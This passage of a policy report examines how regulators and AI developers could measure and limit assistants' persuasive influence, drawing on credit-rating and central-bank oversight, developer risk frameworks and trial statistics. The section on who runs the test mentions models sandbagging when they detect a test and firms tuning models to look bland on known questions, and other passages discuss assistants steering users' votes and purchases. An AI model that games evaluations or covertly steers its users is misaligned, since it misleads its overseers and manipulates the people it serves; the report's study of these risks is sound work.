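The regulator should also add duties when the measured effect is large, but keep the basic duties that come with the user count, such as the audit and researchers' access to data, whatever the result. A large effect is good evidence that a service needs more supervision, but a small one may mean only that the test was mild. If a company could get lighter duties through low results, it would have a reason to test mild changes. Keeping the basic duties also answers much of the objection to qualitative criteria in the Amazon case, because those duties would start as soon as the service passed the user threshold, and only the extra ones would wait for the measurement.

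Trials are less expensive than they seem. By the usual rule of thumb, a trial needs about 10,000 people per group to detect an effect of 2 points on an evenly split choice, but only about 180 to detect 15 points. The large assistant could run its trial on a tiny fraction of its users, though it would have to survey them about their votes. The health assistant would need even fewer people, because stronger influence is less expensive to detect.

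The Commission would need to require a company to run a new trial as part of the risk assessment, because the Digital Services Act gives researchers a right only to existing data. Approved researchers can request data to study systemic risks, and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. Researchers could ask for the records of A/B tests that a company has already run, although the company can object that the records contain trade secrets.

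The biggest gap in the middle course is the health assistant. With 5 million users it would never trigger the duty to measure, so its 450,000 changed decisions would go unmeasured. Lowering the threshold to 5 million would cover it, but also many shops and forums that have little influence over anything important. It would be better to let the Commission order a trial from a smaller service when there is evidence of strong influence over health, money or votes, much as it can designate a smaller model under the AI Act. This would bring back some of the uncertainty that lawmakers wanted to avoid, but the company would at first face only a trial with a few hundred people, much less onerous than the full set of duties.

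Assistants also change too quickly for yearly audits to keep up. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* notes that a designated service must also assess its risks before it adds a feature likely to have a critical impact on them, and that AI companies have little guidance on how to do this. A routine update may not look like a new feature, yet the two releases of GPT-4o in the *Science* study differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. For the large assistant, a gain of that size would nearly triple the number of votes its operator could change, from 318,000 to about 875,000, with no increase in users. The duty to measure should therefore apply to every new model a designated service uses in its assistant, whether or not the company considers the change critical.

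## What the oversight of credit ratings and central bank forecasts shows

Governments had to deal with influential forecasters long before chatbots existed. Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to default, and lenders use the grades when they set interest rates. Central banks publish forecasts of inflation and interest rates, and traders, firms and unions act on them. Economists have measured the influence of these ratings and forecasts for decades, and the agencies and central banks follow detailed rules on how they publish them.

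### How a rating can cause a default

A downgrade can raise a firm's borrowing costs even if nothing else about the firm has changed. Some regulations and investment funds exclude low-rated bonds, which leaves fewer buyers. Many loan contracts also contain rating triggers, clauses that raise the interest rate or require early repayment after a downgrade. In a 2002 survey by the agency Moody's, 87.5% of firms reported such triggers.

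*Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2011) models credit ratings as part of a loop. A firm's rating sets its interest rate, the interest rate affects how long the owners choose to keep paying, and their choice determines the chance of default, which the rating is supposed to measure. For example, a firm might earn 6 million euros a year and owe 100 million. With a good rating it pays 4% interest, and the owners keep 2 million a year. With a bad rating it pays 9%, so the owners would have to add 3 million a year of their own money, and they let it default. Either rating would therefore turn out to be accurate.

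Manso calls these the soft and the tough equilibrium. In his main numerical example, expected losses from bankruptcy are about 10% of the firm's asset value in the tough equilibrium and close to zero in the soft one. As in the bank-run example, accuracy alone can't determine which rating to publish, so Manso wants agencies to consider the firm's survival too. He suggests that the rated firm pay the agency a small fee for as long as it survives, giving the agency a reason to prefer the soft rating. Rated firms already pay agencies in much this way, which critics usually see as a source of bias.

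The loop can also make ratings change suddenly. A small shock, such as a slight rise in interest rates, can remove the soft equilibrium, and a well-rated firm then immediately drops several grades or defaults. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Standard and Poor's explained that it usually left triggers out of its ratings: "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense." Moody's instead tested whether firms could survive their triggers going off. Manso objects that a firm can fail this test and still deserve its good rating, because the scenario tested occurs only if the agency downgrades it.

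More competition between rating agencies doesn't reliably help. In Manso's model, only the tough equilibrium remains if contracts use the lower of two ratings, and only the soft equilibrium remains if they use the higher. In a sample of 50 loan contracts that he cites, 22 used the highest rating, 20 the lowest and 8 an average.

### Separating the rating from the news

As with the restaurant forecasts, a default after a downgrade is poor evidence that the downgrade caused it. *Is There a Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Credit Rating* estimates that some downgrades of already risky firms raised their one-year probability of default by 12.13% or more. The paper considers two explanations, that the downgrades gave the market real information and that they added noise that hurt the firms. A cleaner estimate needs a change in the rating, or in its legal status, that is unrelated to the firm's prospects.

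In *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, Kisgen and Strahan (2010) studied bond yields after February 2003, when the US Securities and Exchange Commission certified a fourth agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service, for use in investment regulations. Dominion had already been rating firms, so certification changed the legal status of its ratings but not the information they gave investors. Yields then moved in the direction of Dominion's ratings. A rating one step higher than those of the other certified agencies reduced a firm's cost of debt by 0.39 percentage points, or 390,000 dollars a year on 100 million dollars of borrowing. Most of the effect came from firms that Dominion rated more favourably than the others did.

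*The Real Effects of Credit Ratings* (Almeida, Cunha and colleagues, 2017) used the sovereign ceiling, the rating agencies' practice of rarely rating a firm above its own government. When an agency downgrades a government, it often has to downgrade the country's highest-rated firms too, whatever their own condition. Slightly weaker firms with ratings below the government's face no such pressure. The study matched 73 firms at or above the ceiling with similar firms below it in the same country and year.

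Firms at the ceiling cut their investment from 26.6% to 17.7% of capital in the year of the downgrade, a drop of 8.9 points, while matched firms cut theirs by 2.6 points. The difference is 6.4 points after rounding, and an estimate that corrects for imperfect matches puts the effect at 8.9 points. Bond yields also rose more for firms at the ceiling. Some of these firms probably kept their ratings, so the effect of an actual downgrade may be larger. But most of the downgrades came during financial crises, when firms had few other ways to raise money, and the effect could be much smaller in calmer years. *Bank Ratings and Lending Supply* (Adelino and Ferreira, 2016) uses the same design to study how bank downgrades affect lending.

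None of these studies needed a rating agency's cooperation, because the ratings were public, as were the bond prices and company accounts used to measure their effects.

### Rules for rating agencies

After the 2008 financial crisis, the United States tried to reduce the influence of credit ratings. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to remove ratings from their regulations and use other standards of creditworthiness. This addresses the influence that ratings have through regulation, which Kisgen and Strahan measured. It doesn't cover rating triggers, which lenders and borrowers write into their own contracts, or funds that choose to hold only highly rated bonds.

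The EU concentrated on how rating agencies work. Since 2011 its European Securities and Markets Authority has registered and supervised them. Agencies must publish their methods, test them against past defaults and keep analysts out of fee negotiations. An agency that rates a government without being asked must announce its publication dates for the coming year and may normally publish only on a Friday after European markets close. The law forbids the supervisor to interfere with a rating's content or method.

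Much of this is easy to enforce. In 2016 the authority fined the agency Fitch 1.38 million euros, partly because senior analysts had told people at its parent companies about government ratings before they were published. It is harder to tell whether the rules have made ratings more accurate or less influential. They applied to all registered agencies at once, during the European debt crisis, so there is no obvious comparison group.

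The effect of American enforcement was tested more clearly. Standard and Poor's and Moody's settled with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage securities and, as *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) recounts, renewed their commitment to quality. The agencies had blamed the complexity of those securities, so *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) examined a simpler product, loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's rating falls. Agencies were slower and less likely to downgrade these borrowers when a downgrade would raise their borrowing costs, and the settlements did not stop this.

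An agency following Manso's advice would also hesitate to downgrade such a firm. But the agencies were more reluctant to downgrade their most profitable clients, which concern for the borrower's survival does not easily explain. Manso's argument for fees holds only if the fee is small compared with the agency's reputation. The banks that made the loans priced in the conflict of interest, and they more often resold the more compromised loans, to buyers who priced it in less. Publishing the methods and conflicts of interest apparently protected the best-informed lenders most.

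### Forecasting and promising

Central banks publish in order to influence what people expect. Morris, Shin and Tong explain in *Social Value of Public Information* that a central bank directly controls little more than the overnight interest rate, which hardly anyone borrows at. Long-term rates, share prices and exchange rates depend on what people expect the bank to do next. Many central banks therefore tell the public where interest rates are likely to go, a practice called forward guidance.

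Central bank guidance can be a forecast or a commitment, and people may react to the two in opposite ways. In August 2011 the US Federal Reserve said that economic conditions would probably justify very low rates at least until mid-2013. People who read this as a forecast of a weak economy had a reason to save, while those who read it as a promise of cheap borrowing had a reason to spend. In December 2012 the Fed moved closer to a commitment by tying low rates to unemployment above 6.5% and inflation forecasts under a limit.

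A central bank's forecast is wrong if events turn out differently, but its commitment fails only if the bank doesn't do what it said. A forecast can miss because the bank did its job. For example, a bank might forecast 4% inflation under its current policy and raise rates because of that forecast, so that inflation is only 2%. A reviewer therefore has to know which policy each forecast assumed.

### What people do with a published forecast

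*Monetary Policy Communications and Their Effects on Household Inflation Expectations* (Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber, 2022) reports a randomized survey of nearly 20,000 Americans in 2018. Participants forecast inflation over the next 12 months, read one of eight pieces of information or nothing, and then gave a second forecast. The researchers repeated the question three and six months later. The table gives the change in expected inflation, in percentage points, compared with people who read nothing.

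| What people read | At once | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| US population growth over three years (2%) | −0.22 | −0.10 | +0.03 |
| Inflation over the past year (2.3%) | −1.03 | −0.03 | +0.20 |
| The Fed's inflation target (2%) | −0.99 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| The Fed's inflation forecast (1.9%) | −1.07 | −0.24 | +0.14 |
| The Fed's full policy statement | −1.19 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
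| A *USA Today* article on the same decision | −0.44 | −0.12 | +0.09 |

The population figure was a placebo to test whether people drift towards any low number they have just seen, and they did a little. If the same drift is part of the forecast's effect, about 0.85 of the 1.07 points came from the information itself. After three months, only the target and the forecast still had a clear effect, and after six months neither did. The researchers regard the positive figure for past inflation as a statistical accident.

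The newspaper article had less than half the effect of the Fed's own statement, although it was shorter and easier to read. Respondents rated newspapers as less credible than friends or social media, which may explain the smaller effect, but the two texts also differed in content.

Expecting higher inflation led people to spend more each month over the next six months, according to both their own reports and scanned purchases, but to buy fewer cars, houses and other expensive items. The effect on total spending was strongest among people with more income and education.

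These effects are large because people knew so little beforehand. Fewer than 20% correctly put the Fed's target at 2%, and almost 40% thought it was 10% or more. Few people come across such information on their own. Coibion, Gorodnichenko and colleagues surveyed households daily around the announcement of a new Fed strategy (*Average Inflation Targeting and Household Expectations*). The share who had heard any news about monetary policy rose very slightly and fell back within days, and people who had heard news were no better than others at identifying the strategy. In van Basshuysen's terms, the Fed's forecasts have good acceptance among households but little reach.

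The survey also measures less than performative power. Researchers could show only true information, so they compared the Fed's forecast with no forecast instead of with a different one. The results therefore don't show how far expectations would have moved if the Fed had forecast 4%.

### When everyone leans on the same signal

If people trust a forecast, publishing a better one might seem bound to help them. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, showed that it can do harm. In their model, each person has a private estimate of the state of the economy, $x_i$, and sees one public forecast, $y$. People want their decisions to fit the economy, but also to fit other people's decisions, as a shop does when it sets prices. The best decision is

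$$a_i = \frac{\alpha y + (1-r)\beta x_i}{\alpha + (1-r)\beta}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the precision of the public forecast and $\beta$ is the precision of the private estimates, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error. The weight people put on matching each other is $r$, between 0 and 1. If both sources are equally precise and $r$ is 0.75, people give the public forecast a weight of 80%, although a person who cared only about the economy would give it 50%. They give it the extra weight because they know everyone else has seen it.

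When the public forecast is wrong, everyone errs in the same direction. The average squared gap between people's decisions and the true state of the economy is

$$\frac{\alpha + \beta(1-r)^2}{\left[\alpha + \beta(1-r)\right]^2}$$

With $\beta = 1$ and $r = 0.75$, the gap is 1 if there is no public forecast. A poor forecast with a precision of one-eighth raises the gap to 1.33, and one with a precision of one-half brings it back to 1. A forecast with a precision of 1, equal to $\beta$, lowers it to 0.68.

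Svensson (2006) pointed out that making the forecast more precise should rarely do harm. It does so only while $\alpha/\beta$ is below $(2r-1)(1-r)$, which is never more than one-eighth, so the variance of the central bank's errors would have to be over eight times that of an ordinary person's. Central banks spend far more on forecasting than any individual does, and Svensson cites evidence that the Fed's forecasts beat private ones.

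Morris and colleagues accepted this and replied with a different case, in which the bank and the public share a mistaken conventional wisdom. The bank has two sources, one affected by this shared error and one free of it. When the affected source carries the error twice as strongly as people's private estimates do, publishing the bank's best estimate gives an average squared gap of 0.39. Publishing only the clean source gives 0.35, even though this discards information. If the affected source carries the error only as strongly as private estimates do, which Svensson considers the sensible benchmark, publishing the best estimate does much better, at 0.20. Which works better depends on how far the bank repeats what people already believe, and Morris and colleagues leave that open.

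They also warn that a central bank takes its cues from the same markets it influences, so the more it succeeds in shaping beliefs, the more those cues reflect its own views. *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information* (James and Lawler, 2007) goes further, finding that a central bank should never publish its information when it can also act on it through policy. This would mean giving up guidance altogether, although Morris and colleagues think that policy works mainly by changing expectations.

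Svensson's reply applies only partly to assistants. An assistant is usually better informed than the person asking, and someone choosing a washing machine has little reason to match other buyers. The danger is greater when people do want to match each other, such as when deciding whether to sell a share or stock up on fuel. The shared-error case is more worrying, because an assistant that learned from the same web pages as its users' friends may make users more confident without giving them new information.

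### How central banks publish

The Fed's rate-setting committee has eight scheduled meetings a year, on dates it announces well in advance, and publishes its members' projections after four of them. Its members stop commenting on policy in public from the second Saturday before a meeting until the Thursday after it. The European Central Bank has a similar week-long quiet period. These rules exist mainly to stop hints from reaching some traders before others, but they also help researchers isolate the effect of an announcement. If nobody from the Fed has commented on policy for ten days and bond yields jump within minutes of the announcement, little else could explain the jump.

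Central banks also publish their uncertainty. The Fed prints the average size of past forecasting errors beside its projections, and the Bank of England has long drawn its inflation forecast as a fan that widens further into the future. After the Bank of England badly underestimated inflation in 2021 and 2022, it asked Ben Bernanke, a former Fed chairman, to review its forecasting. His 2024 report recommended dropping the fan charts and publishing alternative scenarios. A reviewer can assess the old forecasts because they are on record with their dates.

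### What assistants lack

Each of these arrangements depends on conditions that are mostly missing for assistants.

| | Credit ratings | Central bank forecasts | Assistants' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | One current grade per borrower from each agency | A few sets a year | Vast numbers every day |
| Timing | Fixed dates for many government ratings in the EU | Published calendar | Whenever someone asks |
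| Who can see them | Often the public | Everyone | The person who asked |
| Where effects appear | Bond yields, company investment | Interest rates, within minutes | Scattered private decisions |
| Legal purpose | Assess credit risk | Usually stable prices, sometimes employment too | None specific to advice |

The most important difference may be that assistants have no purpose set by law. Parliaments give central banks a goal, so a reviewer can ask whether a forecast that moved expectations helped to reach it. Nobody has decided which way an assistant should move people's choice of insurer or candidate, so a regulator could measure how far it moves them and still have no standard for calling the effect a success. Rating agencies are more like the companies that provide assistants, since they are private firms with paying customers. The EU supervises the agencies' methods and conflicts of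 interest but not the content of their opinions. The same approach would let a regulator check whether advertisers' money affects an assistant's answers without ruling on whether the answers are good.

An AI assistant's operator can measure the assistant's influence far more directly than Moody's or the Fed can measure their own, because it can run A/B tests with accurate answers. A rating agency could not honestly give a random half of firms a worse grade, and a central bank could not publish two inflation forecasts to see which had more effect, so economists had to wait for a new certification or a government downgrade.

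Outsiders can't do this, but some of the publishing rules would help them. An operator could announce the date of each model update in advance, so that researchers could put the same questions to the assistant just before and just after. It could also keep a public, dated archive of its answers to a fixed list of questions, which a later reviewer could check as Bernanke checked the Bank of England's forecasts. A quiet period would be harder to copy, because an operator could freeze its model and instructions for the month before an election but not the web pages its assistant reads.

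## Setting risk thresholds and limits on deployment

An AI developer can measure how much a new model steers people before deciding whether to release it. The measurement could inform that decision in four ways.

| Use of the figure | What a high figure leads to | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Closer study | A small trial, even in a simulated service |
| Part of a risk assessment | A judgement that also weighs other evidence | A stated action, outcome and population, with a range for the result |
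| Line that brings duties | Audits, more trials or extra safeguards | The same test for every firm, repeated on new participants |
| Bar to release | Delay or withdrawal | Good evidence of serious harm despite the safeguards |

The evidence has to be stronger in the lower rows because mistakes there do more harm. A false warning leads to one unnecessary trial, but wrongly barring a useful product takes it away from millions of people, and the firm may well sue.

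Experiments give only lower bounds on how much a system steers people, so a large measured effect can justify a new restriction, but a small effect can't justify lifting an existing restriction.

### What developers and regulators do now

In principle, harmful manipulation can already stop a model's release in the EU. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) offers developers one way to meet the AI Act's duties on systemic risks, but following it is not conclusive proof of compliance.

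According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, developers who sign the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. If a risk is unacceptable, they must reduce it and assess it again until it is acceptable. The code makes the decision to develop, release or use a model depend on that judgement, as the Future of Life Institute (2025) notes in its comparison of company frameworks, but developers decide how much manipulation is acceptable.

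Google DeepMind has come closest to setting a threshold. In September 2025, the company introduced a critical capability level for harmful manipulation, meaning a level at which a model without safeguards could cause severe harm (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under the current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this would plausibly cause additional harm on a severe scale. A lower alert threshold triggers closer study. Once a model reaches the critical level, the company can release it widely only after an internal body accepts a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

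The framework puts no number on "substantially", and Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory. The framework counts only harm beyond what would happen without generative AI. Suppose a campaign could otherwise have hired professional canvassers, who moved people by 6.9 points in the comparison with AI. Only about 6 of the AI's 13 points would then count, although the AI could talk to far more people for the same money. The frontierrisk newsletter's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the April 2026 update overall but objected that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

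OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), after making it one of four risk categories that it tracked on a scale from low to critical in 2023. To be tracked, a capability now has to create a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that persuasion doesn't fit the criteria, without saying which ones it fails, and that many of the risks from persuasion need solutions at the level of society. It said it would handle them through its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave), limits on the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

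Persuasion probably falls short of OpenAI's criteria mainly on severity. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and it would be very hard to show that a swayed election had caused either. Persuasion comes closer to meeting the other criteria. OpenAI counts an outcome as new if AI makes it possible at a much larger scale or lower cost, and chatbots can hold far more conversations than canvassers can. Most of the shift in opinion fades within months, but a swayed election can't be rerun.

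An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Fortune (2025) found the change reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. That argument is weaker now, because a trial with a few thousand people can measure how persuasive a model is in one conversation, though not how a year of use affects someone.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published by May 2026 to meet Californian and EU rules, brought harmful manipulation back into the company's documents as one of four systemic risks. It describes three tiers of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing beforehand.

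In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, but its announced changes concern monitoring, alignment and security. In October it reorganized the Model Spec around five values, one of which is human agency. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that under the new text models should help users make their own decisions, and that OpenAI admits its current models don't yet fully reflect it. Anthropic also addresses these issues in separate documents. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for manipulation, but Anthropic assesses that risk under its Frontier Compliance Framework.

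These policies mostly guard against misuse of a model by people other than its developer. Google DeepMind defines its manipulation level in terms of misuse, and OpenAI's monitoring can catch a customer who runs a covert campaign. Both would probably miss a firm that slants its own assistant, and a firm's power to do so is the kind Hardt and colleagues set out to measure.

### Choosing where to draw the line

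A regulator could derive a limit from a specific harm. Suppose a country has 10 million voters and its elections are often decided by one percentage point. Moving 50,000 voters (0.5%) from the leader to the rival would produce a tie, because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. If 20% of voters ask an assistant about the election, its operator would have to move 2.5% of them. The limit would then be a net shift of 2.5 percentage points in vote choice among those users, in either candidate's favour, during the last weeks of the campaign.

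The top persuasion threshold in OpenAI's old framework was a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest, as Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Mowshowitz is a blogger who opposed removing persuasion from the framework. No experiment has come near that threshold. A model that moves one voter in 40 would count as safe by that standard but could still tie a close election. Akbulut and colleagues argue that, for harm in general, small effects on individuals may add up to a large effect on society.

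The 2.5 points still measure influence rather than harm. On a health question, an assistant that is good at persuading people to take their medicine would score high, and a threshold that penalized it for this would also cause harm.

For questions with a known answer, the regulator can avoid this by limiting the part of the influence that does not depend on whether a claim is true. In the conspiracy experiments, telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims lowered that part from 12.4 to 7.8 points. Its ability to talk people out of a theory fell much less, from 12.9 to 11.0 points. A 10-point limit on the part that does not depend on truth would therefore accept GPT-4o with the accuracy instruction and reject it without, while the same limit on its ability to talk people out of a theory would reject both versions.

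A choice between candidates has no correct answer to score against. If a system measures high for steering people in such choices, that is a good reason for more testing and better safeguards, but weak grounds for blocking a release without evidence that somebody has used that power or is likely to.

The threshold also needs a margin, since testers won't find the most persuasive version of an assistant. In the *Science* study of political persuasion, the best combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, about 1.7 times the average of 9.4. If the same ratio holds for votes and a typical version moves people by 1.5 points, a more persuasive one could move them by about 2.5. This is a rough guide from one study, and the ratio may differ for other subjects.

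OpenAI already applies a safety margin to other risks. It treats tests of a model as a lower bound on what the model can do, and it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. Applying the "can't rule it out" rule to persuasion would flag almost every capable model except those with too few users to change an election. If fewer than 50,000 of the country's voters use an assistant, its operator can't tie the election by changing its answers, unless those users persuade others.

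### How often the line would be wrong

An experiment's result varies by chance, so a test will sometimes flag a harmless service and miss a dangerous one. If vote choice is about evenly split, the chance of an alarm is approximately

$$\Pr(\text{alarm}) = \Phi\left(\frac{e - t}{s}\right), \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}}$$

Here $e$ is the true effect of the version under test, $t$ is the result that sets off the alarm, $n$ is the number of people in each group and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table applies the formula to two invented services, one harmless and one dangerous. The tested version moves people by 0.5 points for the harmless service and by 1.5 for the dangerous one, and a better version of the dangerous service would reach 2.5.

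| Result that sets off the alarm | False alarms, 10,000 per group | Misses, 10,000 per group | False alarms, 40,000 per group | Misses, 40,000 per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 8% | 50% | 0.2% | 50% |
| 1 point | 24% | 24% | 8% | 8% |
| 0.5 points | 50% | 8% | 50% | 0.2% |

If the alarm is set to go off at exactly the level that worries the regulator, it misses half of the services at that level, however large the trial. Lowering the alarm catches more of them but causes more false alarms, and only a larger trial reduces both misses and false alarms. A trial with 40,000 people per group is slightly bigger than all three experiments in the *Science* study combined. The operator of a large assistant could run it within its own service, but few outsiders could afford it.

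False alarms can also outnumber true ones when most services are harmless. Suppose a regulator tests 100 services, five of them dangerous, with 40,000 people per group and the alarm set at one point. It would flag between four and five dangerous services and seven or eight harmless ones. That is acceptable if an alarm only leads to a second trial. After a second trial on new participants, about four dangerous services and fewer than one harmless one would still be flagged. The regulator could reasonably impose duties at that stage.

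It is much harder to tell whether a service exceeds a limit on the total number of decisions it changes. In the home insurance example, the highest plausible total was about 25 times the lowest. With that much uncertainty, a regulator can be about 95% confident that the true total is over the limit only if the middle estimate is at least five times the limit. To be equally confident that the total is under the limit, the regulator needs a middle estimate of at most a fifth of the limit, and even that estimate leaves out actions nobody tested. An estimate between those two values can justify a closer look but not a penalty.

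### Who runs the test

A firm that knows which policy questions a test uses could train its model to be bland on those and leave it as persuasive as before on everything else. A regulator can make this harder by keeping the questions secret until the trial and replacing some of them every year, with a few left unchanged so that results stay comparable. The model may also behave differently if it detects a test. OpenAI's framework lists this problem, known as sandbagging, among its research categories, and suggests using a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability when testers can't overcome it.

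Firms can also decide when to test and which results trigger an alert. Google DeepMind runs a full assessment before it first releases a new model. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if it judges that the version has meaningful new capabilities, based on signs such as size and scores on general benchmarks. These may be poor signs of persuasiveness, which can change between releases of the same size. Google DeepMind may also change an alert threshold after a model reaches it, provided it finds the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level. This may be sensible when the first threshold was a guess, but outsiders should be able to see both thresholds and the reason for the change.

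The operator holds most of the data, so an outside auditor should assign users to groups and see the raw records, at least for any result that would exempt the operator from a duty. Britain's Open Data Institute proposes that answer engines submit risk assessments to Ofcom, the communications regulator, with independent audits. It notes that British online safety law doesn't currently cover standalone answer engines.

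### Limits on a service that scores high

Staged release lets an operator measure a new model's harmful effects while limiting how many users they reach. The operator gives the new model to a random 5% of users and leaves the rest on the old one. With 100 million users, that is five million people, more than enough for the trials above. After the full release, the operator can keep a small random group on the old model for a year to study effects that develop slowly. But even if the trials find little harm, that is weak evidence about what an intruder could do with the same model.

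The theoretical case for limiting personalization is strong, but experiments support it only weakly. Going by the *Science* study, a ban on using personal facts in political conversations would remove only about 5% of the influence, though an assistant's long memory of a user may matter more. A general limit would also make assistants less helpful, since one that can't remember a nut allergy gives worse advice about dinner. A narrower rule could keep what an assistant remembers about a user out of answers about elections.

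Srinivasan, writing in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, proposes that assistants show the sources they relied on and that phones let people switch assistants easily. She would also require published figures on how often answers name their sources, without telling firms how to rank anything. These measures would help publishers and careful readers, but showing sources may not reduce steering, because references made people trust AI search results more even when they were wrong.

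ODI goes further and suggests a duty to cover a sufficient range of views on subjects such as elections and public health emergencies, as British broadcasters must. The small study of opinionated chatbots gives this some support, since fewer people changed their opinion after talking to the balanced chatbot than after talking to the one that always disagreed. Showing people several forecasts could likewise stop them from relying too heavily on one, although models with the same training data may all be wrong in the same direction.

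A duty like this restricts lawful speech, as would a cap on how persuasive an assistant may be. A leaflet that moved voters by three points would be legal. A government that can order an assistant to be more balanced or less persuasive about an election can also use that power against answers it dislikes. Rules on hidden payments, secret instructions and testing carry less of this risk, because a regulator can enforce them without judging which opinions are acceptable. EU law takes this approach to credit ratings. A company can choose to go further, as OpenAI does by restricting campaigning with its products, but this also stops a small party from using a cheap tool to make lawful arguments.

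The evidence is stronger for separating advertising from answers. In the book experiment, most of the steering came from the chatbot's wording rather than from placing sponsored titles first. A rule that lets advertisers buy labelled space but not influence an answer's wording would therefore remove most of the effect. Requiring only a label would not, because a warning and labels did little to reduce the steering.

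A regulator may see the book chatbot's 34-point shift as a warning, but a sales team could put the same number in a brochure for advertisers. Advertisers have little use for the number if the operator isn't allowed to sell them that influence. Publishing the instructions that produced the shift would also help anyone who wanted to copy them. The auditor can publish the size of the effect, the outcome and the population, and share the wording only with the operator and the regulator.

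Forecasters can also limit their influence by delaying forecasts or making them coarser. A forecast published after people have decided can't steer or help them. Coarser forecasts reduce how far a forecaster can move an outcome, but they make small changes near a boundary matter more. Suppose the restaurant website, where a forecast of p makes the chance of closure 0.2 + 0.5p, publishes only "lower risk" or "higher risk", and suppliers read these as 25% and 75%. The chance of closure is then 32.5% or 57.5%, so the website can move it by at most 25 points, half as much as with exact forecasts between 0 and 1. But a restaurant whose forecast rises from 49% to 51% becomes 25 points more likely to close, when an exact forecast would have added one point. Credit ratings have the same problem when a downgrade triggers clauses in loan contracts. Using more bands makes the jumps smaller, but lets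 the website move the chance of closure further.

Withdrawal is the bluntest limit, and its effect depends on what people use instead. When the extension hid Google's AI Overviews, people were just as satisfied with their searches, so they might lose little if Google withdrew that feature. They would lose more if a company withdrew a whole assistant, and many would move to a rival that might steer them as much. If the problem is a new model, restoring the previous one is usually better because it removes the extra influence and keeps the service working.

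Developers already consider rivals when they decide on safeguards. Google DeepMind reasons that releasing a model adds little risk if other public models are as capable and less well protected. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, as long as it says so publicly and remains stricter than the competitor. This reasoning makes sense for weapons, since a terrorist needs help from only one model, and for a campaign, since it can choose among chatbots. It doesn't excuse a firm that can steer its own users, because a rival's assistant doesn't directly influence people who don't use it.
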